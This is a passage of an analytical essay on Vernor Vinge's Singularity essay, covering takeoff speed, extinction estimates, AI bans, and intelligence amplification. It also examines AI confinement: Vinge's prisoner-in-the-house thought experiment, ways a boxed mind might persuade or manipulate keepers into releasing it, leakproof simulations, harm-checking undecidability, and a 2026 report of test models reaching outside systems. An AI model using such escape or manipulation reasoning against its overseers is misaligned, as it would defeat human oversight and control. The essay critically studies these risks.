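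Networks would also make the self less fixed. Minds that can copy and merge parts of themselves could expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem at hand. Vinge thought people could truly know one another in such a world, but he also found it "a lot like the worst case scenario". He did not explain the similarity, but in both cases minds of about human size become parts of larger ones.

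The obvious differences between the two cases are whether the parts agreed to join, whether they can leave and whether they suffer, which are ordinary moral questions. Vinge nevertheless concluded that the new era was "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds with narrow links between them. He was right that merging would make it harder to tell who had harmed whom. But any pain the parts felt would still be real, and the old frame would still fit people who stayed unaltered, because they would remain isolated minds with narrow links.

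Vinge thought some kind of ethics would still apply, and he reassured readers that much of what people value, "knowledge, memory, thought", need never be lost. This is an odd reassurance, because the list leaves out the people themselves. About twenty years later, he sounded more conventional. When Marshall asked him in *time will tell* whether human morality would look pathetic beside such creatures, Vinge answered that he was "very attached to some fairly conventional notions of right and wrong" and hoped they would apply more widely.

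### Reasons for kindness

The essay suggests two reasons a superhuman mind might treat people well. One is a rule that Vinge remembered I. J. Good proposing in the 1960s, the Meta-Golden Rule: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge could not find where Good had written it and asked for help in his bibliography. The closest matches he had found were discussions of "metalaw", a set of principles for dealing with extraterrestrials.

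Vinge called the rule wonderful and paradoxical, and reported that most of his friends didn't believe it because "the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate". The ordinary golden rule can benefit me because a neighbour I help may help me later. With this rule, an inferior can give me little in return, and a superior who could reward me has received nothing from me. I gain only if my superiors find out how I treated those below me and choose to treat me the same way. A series of minds, each expecting a better one to overtake it, might conceivably adopt the rule. But the mind at the top would have a selfish reason to follow it only if it suspected that a superior mind existed.

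Vinge also wrote that if humans could follow the rule, that might be some evidence that such kindness is plausible in this universe. The evidence so far is poor, because although people spend money protecting some endangered animals, they keep billions of other animals in factory farms. Vinge said that Good's advice might come too late. The text reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader* still describes the rule, but its closing passage no longer includes it among the first glimmerings of a later ethics.

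The other suggestion is that a creature built from scratch "might possibly be a much more benign entity" than one descended from predators, because humans carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes them "regard competition in a deadly light". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) credited a friend, Mike Gannis, with a good statement of the case. Gannis said that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only one person to go first, and patted himself on the chest. Vinge accepted the argument but not Gannis's choice of himself.

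Even if Gannis was right, a mind without aggression need not have any concern for others. A farmer who drains a marsh kills the frogs without any hostility towards them. Most of what people do to animals, including the uses that frightened Vinge, is a result of pursuing some other goal, and a machine with no predators in its ancestry could harm people in the same way. Vinge also believed that human rivalry would favour the most capable machines over the safest. That would put a new kind of competitive pressure on minds that had escaped the pressures of evolution.

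Vinge never argued that a mind becomes kinder as it becomes more intelligent, although many of the extropians expected something like this of their Powers. But he also did not explain what would set a machine's goals. In the essay, a creature's character mostly depends on its type, so descendants of predators fight, willing slaves obey and components are dedicated. He told Marshall that many emotions probably arise when a program has to juggle several goals with different deadlines, again taking the goals for granted. Bostrom addressed the question more directly in a 1998 comment, with the example of a superintelligence devoted to making park benches.

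### Bacteria and corporations

Three years after the NASA paper, Vinge looked for a better comparison than livestock. In *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?* (Vinge, 1996), he admitted that people who reason from our treatment of "the dumb animals" have much to fear, but he thought two other kinds of competition would suit the Post-Human era better.

Vinge's first example was competition among bacteria, which can pass genes directly to one another across a very wide range of types. Losers as well as winners contribute genes to later solutions, so he likened the whole kingdom to a library holding four billion years of solutions. His second example was the business corporation. Corporations compete mainly over knowledge, and when one fails, its staff can take their know-how elsewhere. They also merge and split over a far wider range of sizes than bacteria do. Vinge imagined a worldwide system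 with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, whose boundaries keep shifting. Nodes would combine to work on some extremely complex problem and then break up into "smaller souls", some perhaps only human in size. Competition would be "more a sharing in which the losers continue to participate".

Information survives in both examples, but individual bacteria die in enormous numbers, whatever happens to their genes. Vinge's own example of a solution that the library kept is strictly anaerobic bacteria. Oxygen drove them from the open surface of the Earth almost two billion years ago, and they now live in scattered places without air. Humans who lost the surface of the planet in the same way would feel that they had lost a great deal.

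The sharing also depends on very fast connections, which unaltered people would not have. Vinge suggested in 1993 that future minds might tell self from other by the bandwidth of the link between them. By that test, anyone limited to speech and writing would always count as other. The scenario is therefore mostly about how superhuman minds might treat each other. Vinge claimed only that such a world "need not be a cruel world". In his 2010 notes, he was still asking what the unit of natural selection would be in the new era, and he thought the answer might matter more than anything else for long-term optimism.

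### Hard and soft takeoff

By 1998 Vinge had begun to connect the danger to speed. In a message to the extropians' list on 16 September, he divided the future into three cases: no recognisable Singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft one. In a hard takeoff, superintelligence arrives too quickly for anyone to react, while a soft takeoff gives people time to see what is happening and adjust. In the 2003 comments he estimated that a hard takeoff would last a few hundred hours and a soft one decades, perhaps more than a century. By September 2005 he had shortened these estimates to perhaps less than a hundred hours, without obvious warning signs, for a hard takeoff and only years for a soft one.

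Vinge then ranked particular scenarios by likelihood, though he called betting on them "really foolish". He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff through vast numbers of small networked processors. The second was no Singularity, because programmers never learn to manage complex software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's name for humanity and its technology acting as a single organism, which Vinge expected to arrive very gently. He ranked a hard takeoff first even though it was the kind of transition he liked least. A slow transition would be "ever so much safer", he told Max More that month, "and I hope for one."

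In the same set of replies, he described the worst version of a hard takeoff. Two states each run a military programme to build a superintelligence, and each believes that the first to succeed will win for good. They spy on each other with steadily better tools, and the race speeds up until both sides take very big risks in the final hours. "That might be a real extinction event", he wrote. In 2003 he called an arms race perhaps "the most nightmarish" form of hard takeoff, and added that people might surrender all control and judgment to some very destructive goals. This is the most convincing of Vinge's routes to extinction, because much of it consists of frightened governments behaving as they have before, and it requires no theory of what a superhuman mind would want by itself.

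A heading in Vinge's September 2005 talk calls hard takeoff "a Very Bad Thing". He listed an arms race, a "random, innocent experiment" and a marketing coup among the possible triggers. He saw reasons for hope if the change was slow. In the April talk he had said that a soft takeoff might leave time "to create good feeling with the new entities", but he did not say how.

The case for expecting a hard takeoff was fairly thin. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes a 2008 essay in which Vinge pictured a research group trying out variations on its theory until one experiment works and transforms the world "in just a matter of hours." As support, he cited the Slammer worm, malicious code that spread across the Internet in minutes in 2003, and the rise of humans, who could change things orders of magnitude faster than other animals. But Slammer only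 copied itself and didn't become more intelligent. Early humans did outpace other animals, but over many thousands of years, so the comparison supports a large increase in speed without showing that the next one would happen within hours.

Hanson had challenged Vinge in 1998 on how fast the change could come. He pointed out that human progress had accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years while brains ran no faster, and that computers had become far faster without much effect on economic growth. Finney (1998) replied that computers might still be too small a part of the world's total thinking power to matter, and would come to dominate it within a few decades. Hanson answered that even then the economy might double only every two years or so. That would be extraordinary growth by historical standards, but it is only about 0.4 per cent over a hundred hours. Vinge's hard takeoff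 needs something much more abrupt, such as software that improves itself on machines already running.

### Extinction and the unknowable

Vinge sometimes made his gloomiest and his most agnostic claims together. In Elon University's excerpt from the *Wired* interview, he said that machines smarter than people would mean "the end of the human era" just before he called what followed "completely unknowable". The two statements are compatible if the human era ends when humans stop being the leading players, because they could then either survive or go extinct.

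If the world after the Singularity really were unknowable, Vinge could still have called extinction possible, meaning that nobody can rule it out. But nobody could rule out paradise either, so this would be no more reason to worry than to hope. Ignorance alone also can't give anyone a probability, because the figure would depend on how they divided up the possible outcomes, not on evidence. Someone who treats extinction and survival as equally likely puts extinction at one half, while someone who treats extinction, servitude and a golden age as equally likely puts it at one third.

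The mild claim, that prediction only becomes harder, leaves room for more. Let P(S) be the chance that the Singularity happens, P(H) and P(F) the chances that it then comes by a hard or a soft takeoff, and P(E|H) and P(E|F) the chances of extinction in each case. The chance of extinction through the Singularity is

P(E) = P(S) × [P(H) × P(E|H) + P(F) × P(E|F)].

Vinge thought the probability of the Singularity was high unless some other disaster came first, and that a hard takeoff was likely. He plainly believed that extinction was more likely after a hard takeoff than after a soft one, but he put no number on either risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the Singularity is certain and has a 60 per cent chance of being hard. If extinction follows half of hard takeoffs and a twentieth of soft ones, the total risk of extinction is 32 per cent. If extinction is ten times less likely in both cases,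 the total is about 3 per cent, and both totals are consistent with everything Vinge said.

The comparison between fast and slow transitions holds up best. It depends mainly on how quickly people can notice a problem, argue about it and act, which they already know something about. But it holds only if the mild version of unknowability is true, because extra time helps only if people can learn which actions would help.

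### Vinge's later view

From 2005 on, Vinge talked more about other dangers. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a lecture on futures without superintelligence, Vinge (2007) described a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War as "a very plausible civilization killer". He could think of no other threat in which human genius was so explicitly aimed at human destruction. He still called the Singularity the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome, although he had admitted in 2005 that "the Singularity itself could be catastrophic."

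Vinge had long thought that the nearest precedent for the Singularity was the rise of humans among the animals, but by 2010 he preferred to compare it to the Cambrian explosion, the relatively sudden appearance of many complex forms of life about half a billion years ago. In that comparison, many types of mind might arise together, unless the first ones blocked the rest. He thought later minds should welcome the continued presence of ordinary humans, because disasters can happen to anyone and humans are "the all-purpose backup". A prudent superintelligence might well want a backup, but it would not need eight billion humans for that, and a distant copy of itself would probably serve it better.

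Vinge told Marshall, in an interview after his last novel came out in 2011, that his overall opinion had not changed very much. He regretted not mentioning in the 1993 paper that an unrelated disaster, such as a large nuclear war, could stop progress. But he was noticeably more cheerful than he had been in the essay. He said the Singularity would "probably be a very good thing for humanity", and that disasters connected with it were not the most likely bad things that could happen. He did not expect the first mover to wipe out the rest, as modern humans may have done to their nearest rivals, because living would be cheap and cooperation very profitable.

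Cooperation is profitable only with partners who have something to offer. In 1998 Vinge had written that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and would not especially depend on the people who stayed behind. If so, different kinds of superhuman mind might keep peace with one another because it was profitable, but have little reason to cooperate with anyone else. His optimism makes more sense for the routes in which humans become more intelligent, which he found most attractive.

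In Think:Act Magazine's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018), Vinge still worried most about speed, which he called "perhaps the most dangerous issue". He now said a hard takeoff could last anywhere from a few hours to a few months. He pointed out that the resulting superintelligence "could still be us", so it was time to think about being nice. Asked for an optimistic future, he told readers to cheer up, because the Singularity might be the only existential threat facing people that has a significant upside.

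## Why did Vinge think superhuman minds could be neither banned nor confined?

Vinge argued in a few paragraphs of the 1993 essay that people could not avoid the outcomes he feared by agreeing never to build a superhuman mind, or by building one and keeping it locked up. His case against confinement depends on his case against bans more than he made clear, because most ways of holding such a mind safely would make it slower or less useful than a rival's.

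### The competition argument

Vinge didn't believe that laws forbidding thinking machines, like the one in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, could work outside fiction. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Advances in automation bring such large advantages, "economic, military, even artistic", that a law or custom against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first."

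Whether a ban holds depends on what each state expects to gain by cheating. Let *G* be the gain from cheating undetected, *L* the loss if other states find out in time to respond, and *p* the chance that they do. A state then has a selfish reason to comply when

p × L > (1 − p) × G.

If *p* is 0.9, the ban holds as long as the gain is less than nine times the loss, but if *p* is 0.1, the gain must be less than a ninth of the loss. Vinge argued only from *G*, which he took to be enormous. He didn't discuss *p*, although good inspection can offset a large gain.

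States have held back some technologies for a long time. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Many countries outlawed human reproductive cloning after scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and no cloned child is known to exist. The record on germ weapons is mixed. The United States gave them up in 1969, but the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against them and then secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history. The Soviet Union got ahead, which fits Vinge's argument, but the Americans lost little because they had nuclear weapons.

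Abstaining is therefore not always fatal. Restraint has worked best where cheating gained little, as with cloning, or where inspectors had something physical to look for, as with nuclear weapons. The historian Bess (2020) is more pessimistic in *Plan B for Strong AI*. He argues that people should not build human-level machines unless they can show them to be reliably stable and obedient, but he expects that "the logic of arms races will be hard to resist" and sees little reason in history to count on restraint. The record seems to justify a little more hope, although none of the technologies in it offered as large an advantage as superintelligence would.

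Vinge's two arguments are also in tension. If nobody can control a superhuman mind, whoever builds it gains nothing by being first, and a government that believed Vinge completely would have no reason to cheat on a ban. His best reply rests on the words "every advance", because the steps before the last one do bring an advantage, and nobody knows beforehand which step is the last. A government might also fear a rival that doesn't believe the warnings. The competition argument therefore explains convincingly how people could drift into superintelligence, but it is less convincing as proof that frightened governments could never agree to stop.

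### Drexler on bans, and the proposals of 2025

Eric Drexler had already argued against bans in *Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986), the book Vinge was answering on confinement. He wrote that a researcher who abstains leaves the work to others. In his view, a local ban works only where the public has some power over its government, so the most it could achieve is to let "a more repressive state" take the lead. A worldwide ban imposed by force would require one country to conquer the others, including those with nuclear weapons. The world would then have to trust the conqueror to give up the same research and to keep watch forever.

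Drexler thought a negotiated ban was more promising, but he saw two obstacles that don't arise with nuclear weapons. A treaty can define nuclear technology because it needs certain isotopes of rare metals. Ordinary computing, however, "leads in small steps to AI", and each step has medical, military and economic benefits. Software is also intangible, so Drexler asked how anyone could be sure that "some hacker in a basement" wasn't close to a breakthrough. In terms of the inequality, Vinge had argued that *G* was large, and Drexler added that *p* would be small.

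AI development in a basement is less of a worry than it seemed in 1986, because developers now train the most capable systems in data centres full of specialised chips. These chips are the closest AI equivalent to the rare isotopes needed for nuclear weapons, and recent proposals for a ban rely on controlling them. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggested making it illegal to own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would track chips and limit the size of training runs. The Future of Life Institute had published a statement that October calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported it.

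Counting chips raises *p* but doesn't solve Drexler's problem of definition. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a hidden cluster about a thousandth of the original size would be enough after ten years. The treaty would then need ever lower limits or some control over research itself. Such a ban would probably provide a delay rather than permanent safety. Drexler approved of "selective, intelligently targeted delay", as long as people used the time to prepare.

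By December 2026 no major power had agreed to such a ban, which would not have surprised Vinge. But his claim was about governments in deadly fear, and it remains untested because most governments are still much more interested in getting ahead.

### What Drexler proposed instead

According to Vinge, Drexler argued that people could constrain superhuman devices with rules or physical confinement, so that "their results can be examined and used safely". Vinge described such a device as Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution".

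This is only partly fair to the book. The safety chapters of *Engines of Creation* discuss containing replicators, tiny machines that copy themselves. Drexler thought it would be easy to contain them in sealed laboratories or in space, because "Simple replicators will have no intelligence". His most detailed design was the sealed assembler lab, a thumb-sized computer accessory for working with assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule. Its work space, no wider than a human hair, would be surrounded by layers of sensors, a shell of diamond composite, and a small charge that would burn up the contents at any attempt to get in or out. The lab would release information without releasing dangerous devices. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter from a later book on nanotechnology, also describes the lab as a place where a researcher could safely build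 anything.

For thinking machines, Drexler relied mostly on internal checks. He expected an advanced AI to have many parts, with some proposing actions and others rejecting them on ethical grounds, much as a conscience does. He wanted separate teams to build different designs, and AI systems to "check and balance one another". He also pointed out that an automated engineer need not resemble a person, and might just be a large market of simple programs selling services to each other. Vinge's summary fits these passages on rules better than Drexler's passages on confinement.

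Vinge may have been answering unpublished ideas of Drexler's rather than the book. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) recalled discussing AI safety around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky told him to write the ideas up, but he did so only decades later. Vinge could have heard versions of them by word of mouth.

A sealed lab can safely let information out because its contents are mindless and don't choose what to send. A confined superhuman mind would choose what to tell its keepers, who would have to ask why it had told them one thing and not another.

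Drexler wrote that AI systems "Able to think a million times faster than us" "would have more time for second thoughts", and he counted this in favour of trusting them. Vinge used the same million-fold speed advantage to argue that a confined mind would get free. Speed gives a mind more time to do whatever it is inclined to do, so it supports neither argument until someone establishes what the mind is inclined to do.

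Drexler's internal checks are less reliable if they tend to fail together, a problem he partly recognised. In his example, a bridge needs five cables and has ten, each of which snaps about once a year and takes a day to replace. The bridge would probably stand for more than ten million years, but only if the cables fail independently. Similarly, three checkers that each miss one harmful plan in ten would together miss one in a thousand if their errors were independent, but still one in ten if they all had the same blind spot. AI systems that learn from similar data by similar methods are likely to share blind spots. Drexler proposed using different designs, which he admitted would cost more, though he hoped nanotechnology would make the cost easy to bear.

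### The prisoner in the house

Vinge argued against physical confinement with a thought experiment. He imagined a person confined to a house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had "little doubt" that within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. This prisoner is only weakly superhuman, with a human-like mind that runs very fast. Besides the speed gap and the ability to send messages out, the argument assumes that the prisoner wants to leave and that the masters act on its advice.

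The speed gap helps the prisoner less than it seems, because the keepers still read at human speed. If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than they do, five years of its thought take about 2.6 minutes outside. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 650 words in that time. If the keepers read everything they receive, the prisoner can send them little more than a page in those five years.

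The keepers think a million times more slowly than the prisoner in the house. The quarter of a second or so they take to read a word lasts nearly three days for the prisoner. If they spend ten minutes on an answer, the prisoner waits nineteen years, and if they sleep on it, about nine centuries. If the prisoner burns out after three weeks of outside time, in line with Vinge's guess, a keeper who replies once a day gives it about twenty replies in a life of more than fifty thousand years.

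This is a serious handicap, because persuading someone usually involves adjusting to their reactions. The prisoner can polish each sentence for days, but it can't learn about its keepers any faster than they respond. It could rehearse the conversation, but only as well as it understands the keepers, and a human-equivalent mind understands other people only as well as a human does. Most human prisoners don't escape, even though they have years to think about their guards.

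Unlike most guards, the keepers in Vinge's example ask their prisoner for advice. This is his safest premise, since nobody would build a superhuman adviser in order to ignore it. The amount the keepers can read also stops being a limit if they use work they haven't read. A program or an engineering design can be far too long for anyone to check line by line. Keepers who used it anyway would have given up examining the results, which was supposed to make confinement safe. Competition might lead them to do this, since a group that studies each page for a month will fall behind one that doesn't.

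Keepers could also limit how much a confined AI can communicate. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions Roman Yampolskiy's suggestion that such an AI should answer only yes or no. Ten such answers can distinguish at most 1,024 messages, which leaves little room for manipulation or for complex information such as a cure for cancer, although a patient keeper could still learn a lot by asking well-chosen questions.

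Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house, and he assumed without argument that a confined machine would want to get out, as a person would. A machine need not share the human dislike of captivity. The assumption is still plausible, because a machine with a task to do in the outside world could often do it better with more access to that world.

Vinge's "little doubt" is too strong for weak superhumanity. Keepers could quite possibly hold a fast human-like mind for the few weeks it lasted if they were patient, read everything it produced and acted on very little of it. They probably could not if they hurried and used its work in bulk, and keepers also make mistakes. In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that models under test had reached real outside systems, though in the cybersecurity tests Anthropic reported, the models had internet access because someone had misconfigured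 the test.

Vinge's conclusion is easier to defend for strong superhumanity, because the prisoner's advantage is then more than extra time. A mind that understood its keepers better than they understood themselves might need only a page of advice to get out. The keepers could read every word of that advice and still miss what it would do, if it depended on a principle they had never heard of. Vinge presumably chose the weak case to show that even the lesser kind of superhuman mind would escape.

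Even then, keepers could check some outputs. A proof-checking program applies fixed rules to each line of a mathematical proof, and the proof passes or fails regardless of how clever its author was. An AI that could send out only checked proofs would be much easier to use safely than one that gave advice. But there is no such test for a plan to cure a disease, run an economy or win a war, the sorts of things people would most want to ask about.

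### The space heater

In an email exchange on 2 October 2000 about how useful a confined AI would be, James Rogers wrote that he had seen no convincing argument against controlled growth, since an AI "has to obey the same laws of physics and mathematics as everyone else." If people weren't ready when the first AI arrived, they could limit its resources until they were. He thought a constrained AI would still be extraordinarily useful, and that the early technology it developed could help pay to get people off the Earth. He wanted to be watching "from a very safe distance" before anyone removed the constraints.

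In a reply the same day, *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, Dan Fabulich (2000) put less weight on technical escapes than on the chance that the AI would talk people into releasing it, especially if its arguments reached the general public. He found it hard to imagine a liberal democracy keeping an AI locked up permanently while it begged for a little monitored access, perhaps "Just a web browser!" If its keepers cut off all communication, he wrote, they would have "a giant space heater" and might as well switch it off.

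Rogers and Fabulich were partly talking about different things. Rogers wanted to limit the AI's computing resources, which challenges Vinge's premise about speed, while Fabulich was talking about what the AI could say. A machine that ran ten times faster than a person, rather than a million times, could still communicate and do a great deal of valuable work. Rogers was right that there is a wide range between full freedom and silence. His plan is weaker on timing, because the constraints were meant to last until people were ready, and a rival with a similar machine might not wait that long.

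Fabulich's point about the public depends on who has the power to let the AI out. Suppose each person who hears the AI's arguments has a one per cent chance of being convinced, independently of the others. If any one of a hundred people can release it, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If all hundred must agree, the chance is practically zero. An argument good enough to convince one person would probably convince others too, so the real difference would be smaller, but the rules for release would still matter.

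Developers now routinely give AI agents access to the web because customers want agents that can look things up and get things done. Fabulich expected the pressure to grant such access to come from a confined AI's arguments, but so far much more of it has come from the market, which is closer to Vinge's argument about competition.

### A leakproof singularity

Vinge and Fabulich worried about what comes out of an AI's confinement, whereas the philosopher David Chalmers paid more attention to what goes in. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's account of a talk Chalmers gave that year, lists the conditions he set. Developers should create the AI inside a simulated world and give it no input from outside. They should allow no "red pills", named after the pill in the film *The Matrix* that shows the hero his world is a simulation. They should also go slowly. People could watch the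 simulation, but the minds inside must not be able to tell how people were reacting, because they could use those reactions to work out how to manipulate their observers.

This is a better design than Vinge's house, where the prisoner knows who its masters are, what they want and what language they speak. A mind that had never encountered information about humans would find it very hard to write advice that appealed to them.

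However, a mind isolated so completely that it knows nothing about our world can't help with our diseases or wars, unless it discovers something general that people notice and can use. The observers would also find it hard not to send information in. For example, if they kept the simulations they liked and deleted the others, their preferences would affect which minds survived. Chalmers saw that sealing a simulation completely would defeat its purpose. In Chalmers (2010), *The Singularity*, the paper that grew out of the talk, he accepted that just observing a simulated world lets information out of it. He also thought that a superintelligence that wanted to escape from a virtual world almost certainly would.

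Developers of today's leading systems did not meet the first of these conditions. Language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, including much about psychology, persuasion and computer security. Someone could still try Chalmers's approach with a different kind of AI, but they would have to give up the source of most recent progress.

### Rules that rivals would drop

If confinement fails, the makers could try building rules into the mind itself, as in Isaac Asimov's stories about robots that may not harm people. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous machines. He still called Asimov's dream "a wonderful one". He imagined a willing slave a thousand times as capable as its owner, which could grant the owner's every safe wish and have 99.9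 per cent of its time left over. He added "(whatever that means)" after "safe wish", and later writers on AI risk spent a great deal of effort trying to work out what it means.

Alfonseca and colleagues list three assumptions behind Asimov's laws: that programmers are willing to build the laws in, that they are able to, and that the machine can't get around them. Vinge mainly disputed the first. His argument would hold even if the technical problem were solved, because people who knew how to build a safe machine could still choose not to.

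Researchers now use the term "alignment tax" for the extra money or time needed to make a system safe, or the capability lost in doing so. How much the tax matters depends partly on whether it compounds. Suppose a careless developer's systems improve by 10 per cent a month. If safety reduces a careful developer's rate to 9.5 per cent, the careful developer is about 10 per cent behind after two years, a gap it could probably survive. If safety halves the rate to 5 per cent, the careful developer has only about a third of its rival's capability by then.

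The best-known measurements of the tax, from 2022, are encouraging but limited. OpenAI used human ratings of answers from its language model GPT-3 to train it to follow instructions. The training lowered scores on some standard tests, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training material. Human judges preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model. Anthropic found that similar training made small models worse at many tasks but large ones somewhat better. In these cases the tax was small or even negative, because customers will pay more for a system that does what they ask.

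But Vinge was writing about rules *strict enough to be safe*, and nobody has shown that this training is strict enough for a superhuman mind. Stricter rules do seem to slow an AI down more. Suppose an AI agent does a job in a hundred steps of ten seconds each. The job takes about seventeen minutes, or about three and a half hours if a person spends two minutes approving each step. So companies that sell coding agents offer settings that let the agents work without asking each time. Users who turn these settings on are making the choice Vinge predicted, although on a small scale and usually for work that isn't very dangerous.

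Strict rules also harm a developer only to the extent that it faces competition. Drexler wanted the democracies to keep a lead comfortable enough to "proceed with caution", and feared that they would panic if they thought they were losing. A government could remove the disadvantage among domestic developers by imposing the same strict rules on all of them. Foreign rivals would still have an advantage, so a solution depends on whether states can agree.

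### Can anyone check that a mind is harmless?

Vinge doubted confinement for practical reasons, whereas Alfonseca and colleagues set out to show that it is mathematically impossible. They define a superintelligent machine as containable if some procedure stops it from acting whenever its program would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. Such a procedure must determine which programs are harmful.

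Their proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can take any program whatever, together with its input, and always answer correctly whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose now that somebody has a perfect harm-checker, Harm(R, D), which always answers correctly whether running program R on input D will harm humans. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm. It first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and if T ever stops, it runs a routine that is certain to harm people. Therefore

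Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true exactly when T stops on input I.

The harm-checker would then solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so no perfect harm-checker exists. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that nobody can compute whether to contain it.

The proof is correct, but it shows much less about AI than the paper's title suggests. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk pointed out that the proof rules out a method for checking *every* program, while people want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no general procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.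 The researchers added that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

That last suggestion is harder to follow than it was in 2021, because many AI agents now write and run their own code in their ordinary work. But a system that can run any program doesn't necessarily run programs at random. A person with a pencil and enough paper could also carry out any program, as CSER noted, and people mostly do things for reasons. One concession in the reply is that a system can be predictable in principle but far too complicated for anyone to predict in practice.

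Alfonseca and colleagues had conceded much of this themselves. An early version of their paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), noted that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't start a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, and that people sensibly use their phones anyway. They doubted that the same confidence would extend to a superintelligence. Between that version and the published one, the claim in the abstract changed from the impossibility of containment to the impossibility of "total containment". The published paper also allows for approximate methods, whose error rate could be made as small as anyone likes but never zero. Almost everyone would accept a risk that small, if engineers knew how to achieve it.

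The paper's own example now supports the other side, because people have since settled a particular case of an undecidable problem. A busy beaver is a very small program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops, and no general method can identify them all. In 2016 the best program known with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and according to the paper, nobody had yet managed to analyse about forty others. In 2024 an online collaboration resolved all the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof that no five-state program that stops runs for longer. But this took decades of work on programs that fit on a postcard, which offers little encouragement to anyone hoping to analyse a superintelligence in the same way.

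Real computers also have limited memory, and the halting problem applies to machines with unlimited memory. A computer with *n* bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2ⁿ different states, so within that many steps it must either stop or start repeating itself. In principle, somebody could run it and see which happens. But with a single kilobyte of memory, this could take about 10²⁴⁶⁶ steps, which is far too many to run in practice.

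The theorem also allows for a cautious checker that approves a program only if it can prove the program safe, and blocks everything else. Such a checker need never let a harmful program through, but it must block some harmless ones too, because otherwise it would be the perfect checker that can't exist. Undecidability therefore limits usefulness but still allows safety, at least if someone can define harm precisely enough to prove things about it. This resembles Vinge's claim that strict rules reduce performance, though the theorem doesn't establish how large the loss is. The loss would be negligible if the checker blocked one useful program in a million, but if it blocked nearly all of them, the system would be as useless as Fabulich's space heater.

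## Is amplifying human intelligence a safer route?

Vinge thought that even if nobody could ban or confine superhuman minds, people might still influence which kind came first. So he turned to intelligence amplification (IA), which he had hoped would prove clearly safer than AI.

Arguments about intelligence amplification (IA) tend not to separate whether it works, whether it can keep up with AI, and whether amplified people would be any safer. IA could make people more intelligent without enabling them to keep up with AI or making them safer.

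### Starting from a mind that works

Vinge thought IA was very likely "a much easier road" to superhumanity than pure AI. He reasoned that an AI project would first have to figure out what people really are and then build machines that are all of that, while IA starts from a brain, in which evolution has already solved the hardest development problems. He also cited what he called a conjectural precedent, the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals. The precedent is slightly ominous, because in Cairns-Smith's theory the organic molecules eventually replaced the crystals.

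The argument was reasonable in 1993, but AI developers have since made progress without working out what people are. They trained neural networks on enormous quantities of human writing, and the networks gained many human abilities, though the developers don't understand how the networks produce them. Starting with a working brain is an advantage only to someone who can improve it, which is very hard to do without damaging it.

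The idea of IA was already about thirty years old when Vinge wrote his essay. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote about a "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960, and the engineer Douglas Engelbart published a plan for "augmenting human intellect" in 1962. Licklider thought machines would eventually do the thinking alone, after a productive period of partnership that might last ten years or five hundred. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), Carter and Nielsen proposed interfaces that let people work with the representations inside machine-learning models. Nielsen, a physicist, had criticised Vinge's unknowability claim in 1998.

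### The projects

Vinge used the term IA broadly to include any improvement in people's access to information, and he thought most people developing it didn't recognise it as IA. He guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

Computer science departments could have started on most of his list immediately. He suggested giving human–computer teams the problems that people normally leave to machines, such as hill-climbing, in which a program makes small changes to a solution and keeps those that help. Such a program can get stuck when no small change helps, even though better solutions exist, and a person with good displays and controls might see how to reach one. He wanted artists and machines to merge their abilities more closely than labour-saving software required, and he wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of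 humans and computers. He complained that decision-support programs behaved too much like oracles, and thought users should guide them as well as take their advice. He also asked for computers that people could use away from a desk, and noted that companies were already working on these.

Vinge expected the most from networks. Group software could treat a team as a "combination organism", keep it on topic and separate each member's expertise from their ego. He limited this proposal to teams with a shared task, because in politics the software would "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules". The Internet was progressing faster than anything else on his list, and he thought it might bring on the Singularity first. As evidence of its power, he claimed that computer systems would already have collapsed under their own complexity if administrators had not advised one another on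 Usenet, a network of discussion groups.

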